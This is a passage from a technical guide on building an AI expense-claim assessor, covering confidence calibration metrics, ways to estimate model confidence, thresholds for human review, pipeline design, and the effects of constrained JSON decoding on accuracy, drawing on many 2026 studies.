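| Stated confidence | Findings | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts the findings into bands by confidence and weights each band by its size:

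ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of findings in band b, and n is the total. The example gives (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0.02, or about 0.107.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a right finding and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

At a confidence of 0.9, each correct finding adds 0.01 to the sum and each incorrect one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a correct finding adds 0.16 and an incorrect one adds 0.36. The sum is 66.4, and dividing it by 300 gives 0.221. Lower is better for both measures.

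The simplest correction is to replace 0.9 with 0.75, the share of findings that were right. The Brier score falls to 0.206 and the ECE to 0.007. The findings are no more accurate, but the stated confidence now reflects how often they are right. These scores are slightly too good because the correction was derived from the same findings used to score it, so the designer should test it on new ones.

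A system can have a low ECE without separating right findings from wrong ones. For example, a system that gave every finding a confidence of 0.693, the share of findings that were right in this sample, would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.213, only slightly worse than 0.206, so the model's confidence adds little information here even after correction. The ECE also depends on the choice of confidence bands. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

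The sample has to include high-confidence findings, even though checking them feels wasteful. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated such checks on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions. They sampled at random within each confidence band and weighted the results by band size, which gives a valid estimate of overall accuracy even if the confidence is badly calibrated. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger bands received more checks and 4.6 points when every band received the same number. Correcting each band separately takes more checks, because each band needs enough of its own. If 150 of 200 checked findings are right, the true share is probably between about 0.69 and 0.81.

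Using a second model to do the checking rarely saves human work, because someone must first measure that model's own errors, which also takes human labels. Under idealised assumptions, Choi and colleagues found a saving in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on text questions, and in none on questions with images.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to record a model's confidence is to ask it how likely its finding is to be right. Any model can be asked, but the quality of the answers varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Random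 guessing with a stated confidence of 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

More recent models still differ a great deal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents that answer questions, *Jev in Medicine* (2026) used medical questions, and *EarthRecord* (2026) asked about changes in satellite images. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had a model estimate its chances on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis.

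| Model | Task | Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent questions | About 98% on average | About 82% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medical questions | 80 to 90% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Satellite images | At least 90% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Satellite images | At least 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite images | At least 90% | 84.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% on average | 10.3% |

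Overconfidence is common but not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 stated confidence of 90 per cent or more in only 1.9 per cent of its runs, and its low-confidence answers were right 79 per cent of the time. Discounting every model's stated confidence by the same amount would make Opus 5.5's estimates worse. The open conjectures are far harder than anything in an expense claim, so the result on them mainly shows how badly calibration can fail on an unusual task.

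In the medical results, a reviewer who checked only the answers for which GPT-6 Sol stated less than 90 per cent confidence would have missed 180 of its 237 errors. Stated confidence can be even less informative in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

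*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which calibration improved when a model was asked to give several possible answers with a probability for each. For a finding, the model could divide 100 per cent between "met", "not met" and "unresolved". However, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompts alone don't consistently remove overconfidence.

### Repeating the question

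Another method is to run the model several times with some randomness and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs return "met", the confidence is 0.8. This doesn't depend on the model's ability to judge itself, but ten runs use about ten times as much compute as one. The results are also coarse, since five runs allow only six values from 0 to 1.

The main weakness of using repeated runs to measure uncertainty is that a model can repeat its mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash initially got 229 of Wu and Xiao's 761 vocabulary questions wrong. For 93 of these, all ten further runs gave the same wrong answer. Taking the majority answer corrected only 38 per cent of the initial errors. On a shared set of 456 questions, disagreement between the runs ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.616, about the same as stated confidence.

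Different models can make the same mistakes, so asking several is a less independent check than it seems. Of the questions that both models answered and GPT-6 Astra got wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78 per cent wrong, compared with the 29 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Comparing their answers is more likely to catch a random slip, such as a misread digit, than a misunderstanding that several models share.

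### Reading token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a program may be able to read the probability of `met` directly. For longer answers, the program can use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps length from lowering the score.

Many leading models don't reveal their token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, had to leave this method out when they tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the evidence comes mostly from open or older models. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that token probabilities are better calibrated in some settings than in others and may be less reliable for recent reasoning models. One likely reason is that such a model has already settled on an answer in its reasoning, so the final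 code looks almost certain.

The result also depends on what text precedes the answer when confidence is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), stated confidence or token probability. A reader therefore can't properly interpret a recorded "0.73" without knowing what text came before the answer.

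### Using a separate scorer

A separate scorer is a second model or program that judges each finding after the first model has produced it. CONSTRUCT, which Goh and Mueller developed at the company Cleanlab, does this for structured outputs such as JSON records. It sends the original input, the schema and the output to a verifier model in five parallel calls:

1. One call argues why the output might be wrong, then scores the output as a whole.
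2. One call scores every field from 0 to 100.
3. One call chooses one of five phrases for every field, from "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0).
4. Two calls with different instructions list the fields that seem wrong, then score the whole output. A listed field gets 0.1 and any other field gets 0.9.

A field's score is the average of its four results. Suppose the model had wrongly recorded 2b as "met". If the verifier gives it 40 out of 100, chooses "Uncertain" (0.25), and lists it as wrong in one of the last two calls, the field scores (0.4 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9)/4, or about 0.41.

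The score for the whole record is the average of the three direct scores and two harmonic means, one for each set of field scores from steps 2 and 3. For n fields with scores Sᵢ, the harmonic mean is n / Σ(1/Sᵢ). If four fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.78 and the harmonic mean is 0.35. The harmonic mean suits a record in which a single wrong finding can reverse the decision, because one low field score reduces it sharply.

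On four datasets and with outputs from five models, CONSTRUCT detected wrong records and fields better than token probabilities or simpler verifier prompts. Goh and Mueller work for the company that makes it, but they have published the code and the datasets. CONSTRUCT's scores rank outputs by how likely they are to contain an error, but they aren't calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.41 doesn't mean a 41 per cent chance of being right. An employer who wants a probability has to check a sample of findings and use the results to convert the scores.

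Decision models, a newer kind of scorer, choose from fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing any text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on finding errors in text. The best one matched GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy of about 83 per cent in checking whether a text agreed with its source. Running it on 2,675 texts cost 9 cents, compared with about 11 dollars for GPT-6 Sol.

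The two models made opposite kinds of mistakes, though. The decision model missed 31.5 per cent of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 28.8 per cent. For a payment system, GPT-6 Sol's errors may well be preferable, since a false alarm leads only to a review. The decision models were also overconfident, but most only mildly.

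#### The four methods on the same invoices

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared all four methods on 267 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices, about 73 per cent of them correctly. Kumar's own scorer has the model read each document twice, once field by field and once as a whole. It then combines 40 signals, including how well the two readings agree and how legible the scan is.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
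|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.705 |
| Stated confidence | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.692 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.075 | 0.183 | 0.744 |
| Separate scorer | 0.199 | 0.136 | 0.928 |
| Separate scorer, corrected | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.926 |

A system that stated 0.73 for every field would have a Brier score of about 0.195, which is better than the scores for token probability and stated confidence. Before correction, the separate scorer was less well calibrated than agreement across runs but ranked the fields much better. The scorer is the better starting point because correction can fix calibration but can do little to improve a poor ranking.

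The comparison favours the scorer because it was trained on 1,072 labelled fields from the same collection, while the other methods needed no training. The comparison also covers only one older model. Still, the legibility signals alone produced a better ranking than a scorer trained only on token probabilities. If a scan is blurred, a model may assign high probability to the wrong digits, and a program that measures the blur can flag this.

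A correction may not carry over to other documents. When Kumar applied the scorer to shop receipts, it still ranked the fields fairly well (AUROC 0.858), but its ECE was 0.237. A new correction based on labelled receipts reduced this to 0.025. Designers should expect to recalibrate whenever the model, prompt, policy or document type changes.

### When to refer a claim to a person

Suppose a wrong approval costs the employer 50 euros on average and a review costs 6. If p is the probability that an approval is right, the expected loss from accepting it without review is 50 × (1 − p) euros. A review is worthwhile if this loss exceeds 6 euros, or when p is below 1 − 6/50 = 0.88.

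When a claim depends on one uncertain finding with a stated confidence of 0.9, the expected loss from approving it is 5 euros. A review costs 6 euros, so the claim passes without one. But findings with that stated confidence were right only 75 per cent of the time. At 0.75 the expected loss is 12.50 euros, so a person should review the claim. Across 200 such claims, approving them all without review would lose about 2,500 euros, while reviewing them all would cost 1,200. A review would be worthwhile even at 0.81, the upper end of the likely range.

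The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If reviewers catch only 80 per cent, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 50 × (1 − p), and the threshold falls to 0.85. The calculation should also count only the amount in doubt. If the policy allowed partial payment and only the 18 euros of extras were in doubt, the expected loss at a 25 per cent chance of error would be 4.50 euros, less than the cost of a review.

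The threshold is for possible model errors. It makes little sense for finding 2b, because a reviewer would only discover that the screenshot is missing and ask for it, which the system can do itself. A question about the policy's wording should likewise go to the policy's owner, however confident the model is about its reading.

Other models can handle some doubtful cases before a person sees them. Liu and colleagues had the strongest decision model judge each text, then passed its least confident verdicts to two other models. This improved balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three of five types of error. They chose the best settings on the same texts they used for scoring, so the gain in practice is probably smaller.

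### When several findings must all be right

An approval may rest on four findings, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.88. If their errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, which is below the threshold. The expected loss is then 9.27 euros, and the claim should go to a person. A system that compares each finding with the threshold separately would approve it.

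Errors are often correlated, for example when one blurred receipt supplies both a date and a price. The probability that all four findings are right is 0.95 if they always fail together, which makes the expected loss only 2.50 euros, but it is 0.80 if no two ever fail together. The same four confidence figures can justify either decision, depending on how the errors are correlated.

The effect of correlation between errors varies in Goh and Mueller's accuracy figures. GPT-5 extracted personal information into 56 fields and got 97.9 per cent of them right. If errors were independent, about 30 per cent of its records would have been entirely right, but the actual share was 46 per cent, so errors tended to occur in the same records. On financial news, with seven fields and 94.9 per cent accuracy per field, independent errors would have made 69 per cent of records entirely right, and the actual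 share was 70 per cent.

The employer can check whole claims instead of guessing how errors in the findings are correlated. If a person checks 200 claims that the system would approve and counts those in which every finding is right, the result already reflects any correlation.

### Words, numbers and what to store

If confidence is recorded as a number, a program can compare it with a threshold and an auditor can test it against results. But the number can look more precise than it is. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2024 finding that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80 and 100 per cent, in multiples of 5. So a stated 95 per cent may mean little more than "fairly sure".

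Words are easier to read, but people may interpret them differently. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, people rated how clearly 240 AI responses communicated uncertainty. Overall agreement was barely above chance, at 0.039 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet pairs of raters who judged at least five of the same responses agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.602. The raters judged only partly overlapping sets of responses, so it is hard to say which figure is more accurate.

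Words that express uncertainty are more useful when they are defined, as in ICD 203's probability ranges. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) instead defines its labels by a procedure. "High" means that every repeated attempt extracted the same value and that the source states it directly. This tells a reader how the system chose the label, but an error that the model repeats every time could still be labelled "High", so it is better to base the labels on checked results.

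For the expense record, this suggests a code for the kind of uncertainty, a sentence about the case, and a number only for possible model error. Suppose the employee explains the extras with a blurred receipt for printing, and the model now records criterion 4 as met:

```json
{
  "criterion": "4",
  "finding": "met",
  "uncertainty": [
    {"code": "possible_model_error",
     "note": "The receipt for the 18 euros is blurred.",
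     "confidence": {
       "stated": 0.9,
       "corrected": 0.75,
       "method": "asked the model once",
       "sample": {"id": "CAL-12", "checked": 200, "right": 150}
     }}
  ]
}
```

The uncertainty field is now a list, because a finding can be doubtful for more than one reason. The stated figure stays in the record so that an auditor can recalculate the correction later. The method and the sample show where the numbers came from, which matters because Kim and Kang got very different results for identical answers. The system can turn the entry into a sentence for the reviewer: "Of 200 checked findings with this stated confidence, 150 were right."

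## Filling the record while the system runs

The expense record has a place for every finding, quotation and doubt, but the designer must choose which part of the system supplies each value. The easiest approach is to give a language model the documents and the schema and ask for the whole record at once. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that did this with industrial shift logs. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections.

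### Who supplies each field

The engineers then listed every output field in a spreadsheet, beside the input it came from, and asked whether the value already existed there. This took hours, not days, and more than half of the fields turned out to need no model. For the expense record, the same exercise might give this result:

| Supplier | Values |
|---|---|
| Copied from the system | Identifiers, times, versions, and the dates and amount on the claim form |
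| Looked up by a tool | The trip approval's status, the policy in force, each document's digest |
| Written by the model | The room price on a scanned bill, the findings on 2b and 4, quotations, notes |
| Computed by a rule | The findings on 1, 2a and 3, most uncertainty codes, the decision, the pivotal conditions, the alternatives |
| Added by a person | The human action and any correction |

The division depends on the form in which information arrives. If the hotel sends an electronic invoice, a program can copy the price without the model having to read it.

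A model should not write a value that the system already holds, because it can at best reproduce the value and may get it wrong. In a test of small models reported in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model was asked to schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo. It produced a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would have accepted the entry. If the user had entered the duration in a form, a program could have copied it without error and without using any output tokens.

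Microsoft's revised system builds each entry from the source record and then adds only the fields that need judgment. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the system keeps the source's value and logs the mismatch. For example, if the source gives the amount claimed as 540 euros and the model returns 450, the entry keeps 540, and developers can see from the log that the model may have misread other parts of the form.

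Some values that the model has to write can also be checked against independent facts. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats every field an agent writes about a planned action as a claim to be checked against what the server already holds. It compares the policy rules the agent cites with the current policy, the effect the agent expects with the actual instruction and the limits of the user's request, and the agent's risk rating with the server's own. The free-text summary can't be checked this way, so it carries no authority. High stated uncertainty sends the action to review, but low uncertainty doesn't count as evidence in the action's favour. The same rule would suit the expense record, where a model's confidence can send a claim to a person but shouldn't approve one by itself.

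### The pipeline for an expense claim

With the suppliers settled, the system can process a claim in six steps:

| Step | What happens | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieve | A program fetches the claim form, hotel bill, trip approval and policy | Retry, then stop and alert the operator |
| 2. Assess each criterion | The model reads the price on the bill and assesses 2b and 4. Rules assess 1, 2a and 3 | Retry once, then mark the criterion unresolved, with a code for a failed assessment |
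| 3. Write findings | The model puts its assessments into the required format, and a program checks the quotations | Ask once for a correction, then mark the criterion unresolved |
| 4. Compute the decision | The decision rule combines the findings | Refer the claim to a person |
| 5. Validate | A program checks the complete record | Refer the claim to a person and report the failed check |
| 6. Store | The system saves the record, then releases the decision | Hold the decision and retry |

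At the first step, the program has to distinguish a document that doesn't exist from one it couldn't fetch. If the approval database is down and the system treats an approved trip as unapproved, it wrongly refuses the employee's request.

The easiest failure to miss during assessment is a reply cut off at its length limit. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 hard mathematics problems, using a long JSON format and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The model hit the limit on 49 problems and got 45 of those wrong. The scoring program took the last number in the text when it found no proper answer field, so even an unfinished reply could yield an answer. A rationale system should discard any reply that stopped at the limit, however complete it looks.

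The model may need to look something up while it assesses a criterion, such as hotel prices for the nights of a trip. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude can call tools with parameters that fit a schema and return its answer in a fixed format within the same request. The schema would ensure that a price search includes a date, but not that the date matches the trip. A program can check the date against the claim form.

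The decision rule needs to confirm that all five findings are present before it combines them. A rule that approves any claim that has no "not met" finding would approve a claim whose finding on personal purchases is missing.

Validation checks what the earlier steps could not guarantee. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes that the format guarantee doesn't extend to number ranges or text lengths, so a program has to check afterwards that the number of nights is at least 1. The program can also check that the items on the bill add up to the amount claimed. If a check on a copied or computed field fails, the cause is probably a bug, and running the model again won't help.

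The system should save the record before it releases the decision. Otherwise a storage fault could leave the employer with a payment but no record of the reasons for it, and any record written later would be a reconstruction. The system also needs to assign each record an identifier before it first tries to save it, so that a retry doesn't create a duplicate.

The system should limit retries at every stage and keep the failed attempts. If it reruns the model until a record passes every check, it selects for records that pass, and those are not always correct.

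#### When there is nothing to report

Separating the fields at first raised the share of Microsoft's outputs with all required sections from 0 to only 47 per cent. The engineers compared the failures with the inputs and found that every failing log came from a shift in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The program had nothing to sort for those shifts, so it left sections empty, and a reader couldn't tell a quiet shift from a fault.

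They changed the program to write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. This and similar fixes raised the share to 73 per cent and then to 100 per cent. The test used 15 synthetic logs, and the final figure measures only whether the sections had content, not whether the model classified events correctly. An expense claim without extras also needs such an entry, stating that the bill lists only the room.

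### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding forces a model to follow a format as it writes. At each step, a program finds the tokens that could continue a valid record, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1.

Suppose the model has just written `"finding": "` for condition 2b, and that each possible next word is one token. It gives `unresolved` a probability of 0.45, `met` 0.30 and `probably` 0.25. The schema doesn't permit `probably`, so the program blocks it and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.75. This raises `unresolved`, the right answer, to 0.60 and `met`, the wrong one, to 0.40.

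Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove the general version. If Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, then for any answer of n tokens that the schema permits:

P(answer with constraint) = P(answer without constraint) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Z is never greater than 1, so with the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, the constraint cannot make a permitted right answer less likely. The same is true of permitted wrong answers. In the example, a quarter of the replies would have been invalid without the constraint, and a program would have caught them. With the constraint, some of these become right answers, and others become wrong answers in a valid form that the program would not catch.

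The proof also depends on the schema permitting the right answer. If the designer had allowed only `met` and `not_met`, the program would block `unresolved` as well. The only permitted word with any probability would be `met`, so the model would write it every time, even though it originally gave `met` a probability of only 0.30.

### Does it harm reasoning?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether fixed formats make models reason worse. Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers.

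Ray tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5 per cent of outputs fitted the schema and 19.7 per cent of answers were right. When constrained decoding enforced a schema with room only for the answer, all outputs fitted it but only 11.0 per cent of answers were right. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 39.0 to 23.7 per cent. In the calendar task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 91.5 per cent of 200 cases with the prompt alone and in 48.0 per cent with the enforced schema.

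The loss in the main test is smaller if only answers that a program can use are counted, because many of the right answers from the prompt alone were in broken JSON. By that measure, the prompt alone scored 12.0 per cent and the constraint scored 11.0 per cent. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with the constraint because it was poor at following the format by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and expected format with and without the constraint. With the constraint, accuracy stayed the same or improved. On school mathematics problems in JSON, Qwen3-8B rose from 56.7 to 90.9 per cent, mainly because many of its unconstrained outputs could not be parsed. Qwen3.5-9B, which already kept to the format, rose only from 91.2 to 91.9 per cent. The parser also rejected valid JSON inside a Markdown code block,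 which many real systems accept, so the improvement would be smaller with a more tolerant parser.

Accuracy did fall when models had to reason inside a JSON field instead of in ordinary text. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of eight names. With constraints in both cases, Qwen3.5-9B solved 62.7 per cent when it reasoned inside JSON and 70.5 per cent when it reasoned freely and then wrote the answer as JSON. The larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1 and 83.9 per cent respectively.

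*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also attributes most of the loss to the prompt. Six open models averaged 61.5 per cent when they answered freely, 57.3 when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7 when constrained decoding also enforced it. The test recovered answers from malformed outputs where possible, which probably explains why the constraint brought no improvement. The constraint would look better in a system that rejects malformed records.

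Most of Ray's main result fits this explanation, since a small model that has to give the answer immediately has no room to work it out first. The calendar result is harder to explain. All the outputs were already valid without the constraint, so a constraint that permitted every valid output should have changed almost nothing. The decoding software may have been stricter than the schema, for example by requiring a fixed field order or specific spacing, but Ray didn't test this. Of the 104 failures, 102 were wrong only in the duration, which also suggests a specific fault more than a general loss of reasoning.

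Ray and Nguyen et al. reach different conclusions about the constraint itself but recommend much the same design, in which the model reasons freely and the result is formatted afterwards. In a smaller test by Ray with four models, accuracy was 26.8 per cent when the schema had a field only for the answer, 36.5 per cent when it also had a field for reasons, and 40.7 per cent when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer. Lee et al. compared reasoning and formatting in a single call with free reasoning followed by a second call for formatting, across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Using the second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and worsened it in 2.

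A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Two cheaper methods need only one call:

- Thinking: many models can reason in a separate section before they begin the visible answer. In Lee and colleagues' test, this improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11.
- Switching: the model writes freely until it produces a set token, which turns the constraint on. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

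#### Larger models

Larger models lose much less accuracy. Fan found no meaningful difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard mathematics, where it scored 89.3 per cent in free text and 88.7 in JSON. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on 133 competition problems, but it solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance. With thinking turned on, the gap narrowed from 5.3 to 2.3 percentage points. Fan asked for JSON in the prompt and didn't test strict constrained decoding on these models.

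*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a prompt against an enforced schema on an order-taking task, using a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b. The model's content was 83.0 per cent correct with the prompt and 81.3 per cent correct with the schema, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The length of the format also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, but its accuracy fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent in Fan's. Fan's format was 1,774 characters long and required the model to restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step. Raising the token limit to 8,192 brought accuracy back to 84.0 per cent. With a short format that had one field for reasoning, the model did at least as well as in free text. This is another reason to have programs fill most of the record, which keeps the model's part short.

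Designers should be careful with less common formats. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but its mathematics score fell by 59 percentage points with enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the answer.

An expense claim takes little reasoning, so a current large model probably won't perform noticeably worse when it has to use a short JSON format, especially with thinking turned on. A small model that runs on the employer's own computers needs testing first, with and without the enforced format.

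### Reasons first or finding first

The stored expense record lists each finding before its note, which suits a reader. But a model writes one token at a time, so if it fills the fields in that order, it must choose the finding before writing any reasons.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, shows how much this can matter. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a short prompt that asked for the situation and the task first, the model was right in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. With two versions of a prompt of more than 60 lines, which also encouraged it to lead with its point, it was right in 0 and 30 per cent of trials. In one reply, it wrote "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.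 The long prompts differed in many other ways, thinking was turned off, and this is a single trick question, so the size of the effect won't carry over to expense claims. But the reply shows how a record could contain a sound note and the wrong finding.

Leaving out the reasons altogether can be worse. In Fan's test, GPT-4o solved 56.3 per cent of the hard problems in free text, 17.0 per cent when the JSON format had room only for the answer, and 58.7 per cent when it also had one field for reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 scored above 90 per cent with both JSON formats.

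Putting the reasons first also has drawbacks. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) compared the two orders in models that interpret images. Without extra training, the models produced more hard-to-parse outputs when the reasons came first, though constrained decoding should prevent most such errors. The order also affected one model, LLaVA, far more than another. Reasons also take tokens. In one of Fan's comparisons, GPT-4o-mini used a median of 752 tokens and reached 60 per cent accuracy in free text, compared with 328 tokens and 10 per cent when it had to submit only the answer.

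For condition 2b, the model could therefore return this:

```json
{
  "criterion": "2b",
  "quotes": [{"document": 3, "text": "The other hotels were full."}],
  "note": "The comment names no hotels, dates or prices, and there is no proof.",
  "finding": "unresolved"
}
```

A program then rearranges the fields for the stored record. The designer should check that the model's provider keeps the schema's field order, because order has no meaning in JSON. Google, for example, announced better adherence to field order in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). If the model generates reasoning before it answers, the order probably matters less, since that reasoning comes before all the fields. Writing the note first allows it to influence the finding but doesn't prove that it did.

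### One call or one per criterion

The model can assess all criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Separate calls keep the judgment on one criterion from influencing the next, but they require sending the same documents several times.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured the difference on 5,003 judgments about 1,021 texts, such as essays and chatbot replies. They used three fast, lower-priced models:

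| Model | Calls | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One per criterion | 12.1 | 0.87 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One per text | 3.9 | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | One per criterion | 11.0 | 3.30 | 20.59 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | One per text | 3.7 | 2.33 | 11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One per criterion | 11.2 | 4.25 | 4.18 |
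| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One per text | 3.7 | 2.94 | 3.40 |

Separate calls meant about five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because output tokens make up most of the cost and a model has to reason about every criterion either way. The cost gap tends to widen with the number of criteria. Separate calls to Gemini cost 1.3 times as much on texts with two criteria and 2.5 times as much on texts with ten.

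Neither method was clearly more accurate overall. In 27 comparisons of the same model on the same texts, single calls were clearly better in two, both on learners' essays, and clearly worse in two. The other 23 showed no clear difference.

Each failure affects more judgments with single calls, though. DeepSeek lost nine judgments to nine failed requests with separate calls, and 24 judgments to only five failed requests with single calls. Another two judgments were missing or duplicated in single-call replies that were otherwise intact.

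The study doesn't show which method is faster, because Rao and Callison-Burch sent more requests at a time in most of the runs with separate calls. Luna finished both runs in about 14 minutes. In a live system, the calls for one claim can run at the same time, so the employee waits only for the slowest call.

At these prices, an average judgment in a separate call cost about 0.4 cents with Gemini and 0.04 cents with Luna. Longer texts and stronger models cost more. In *Autorubric* (2026), 5,586 judgments on long research reports cost 130 dollars, or about 2.3 cents each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost roughly six times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. Since the model assesses only 2b and 4 in the expense claim, separate calls seem worth the small extra cost. But for a policy with 50 criteria and long patient notes, it may be better to group related criteria.

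Separate calls can cost less if each prompt puts the documents first and the criterion last. Some providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening, so this order lets them reuse the documents as well as the instructions. In the study, each prompt put the criterion before the text, so little beyond the instructions could be reused.

A decision model, which returns only probabilities, can judge all criteria in one request at far lower cost. One such model, Jev, made the same 5,003 judgments for 6 cents. In 27 comparisons with the three language models using separate calls, Jev was significantly less accurate in 4 and more accurate in another 4. It can't supply quotations or notes, so it could fill only the finding.

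### Valid in form and wrong in content

Constrained decoding makes it easy to report that 100 per cent of records are valid, but validity can rise while the decisions get worse. In Ray's main test, the share of outputs that fitted the schema but contained a wrong answer rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent. A check of form alone would have rejected many of the wrong answers before constrained decoding was introduced, but none afterwards.

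An enforced schema also does little to stop a weak model from accepting orders it shouldn't. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Gemma-2-2B accepted orders unsafely in 45.0 per cent of cases with the prompt alone and in 41.7 per cent with the schema. The paper recommends that a separate program check valid output against the business's rules before it triggers any transaction.

For the expense claim, such a program can catch a wrong total, a trip that ends before it starts or a finding of "met" without any evidence. It can't tell when a genuine quotation fails to support a "met" finding. Catching that kind of error takes a person, or at least a second assessment, and the sample of findings that people already check for calibration can be used for this too. Beside the validity rate, the employer should report the share of records in that sample that are valid but contain a wrong finding.

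The sample also gives the employer a set of test cases to rerun after any change to the model, prompt, schema or decoding software. In Ray's test, SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs ran it. Some changes come without notice, so it makes sense to rerun the cases on a schedule too. When Fan repeated one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the long JSON format, accuracy was 60 and 63 per cent instead of 93, while results with shorter formats stayed the same. Fan suspects a change in the provider's service but couldn't confirm it.

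## Testing whether the reasons are sound and whether they drove the output

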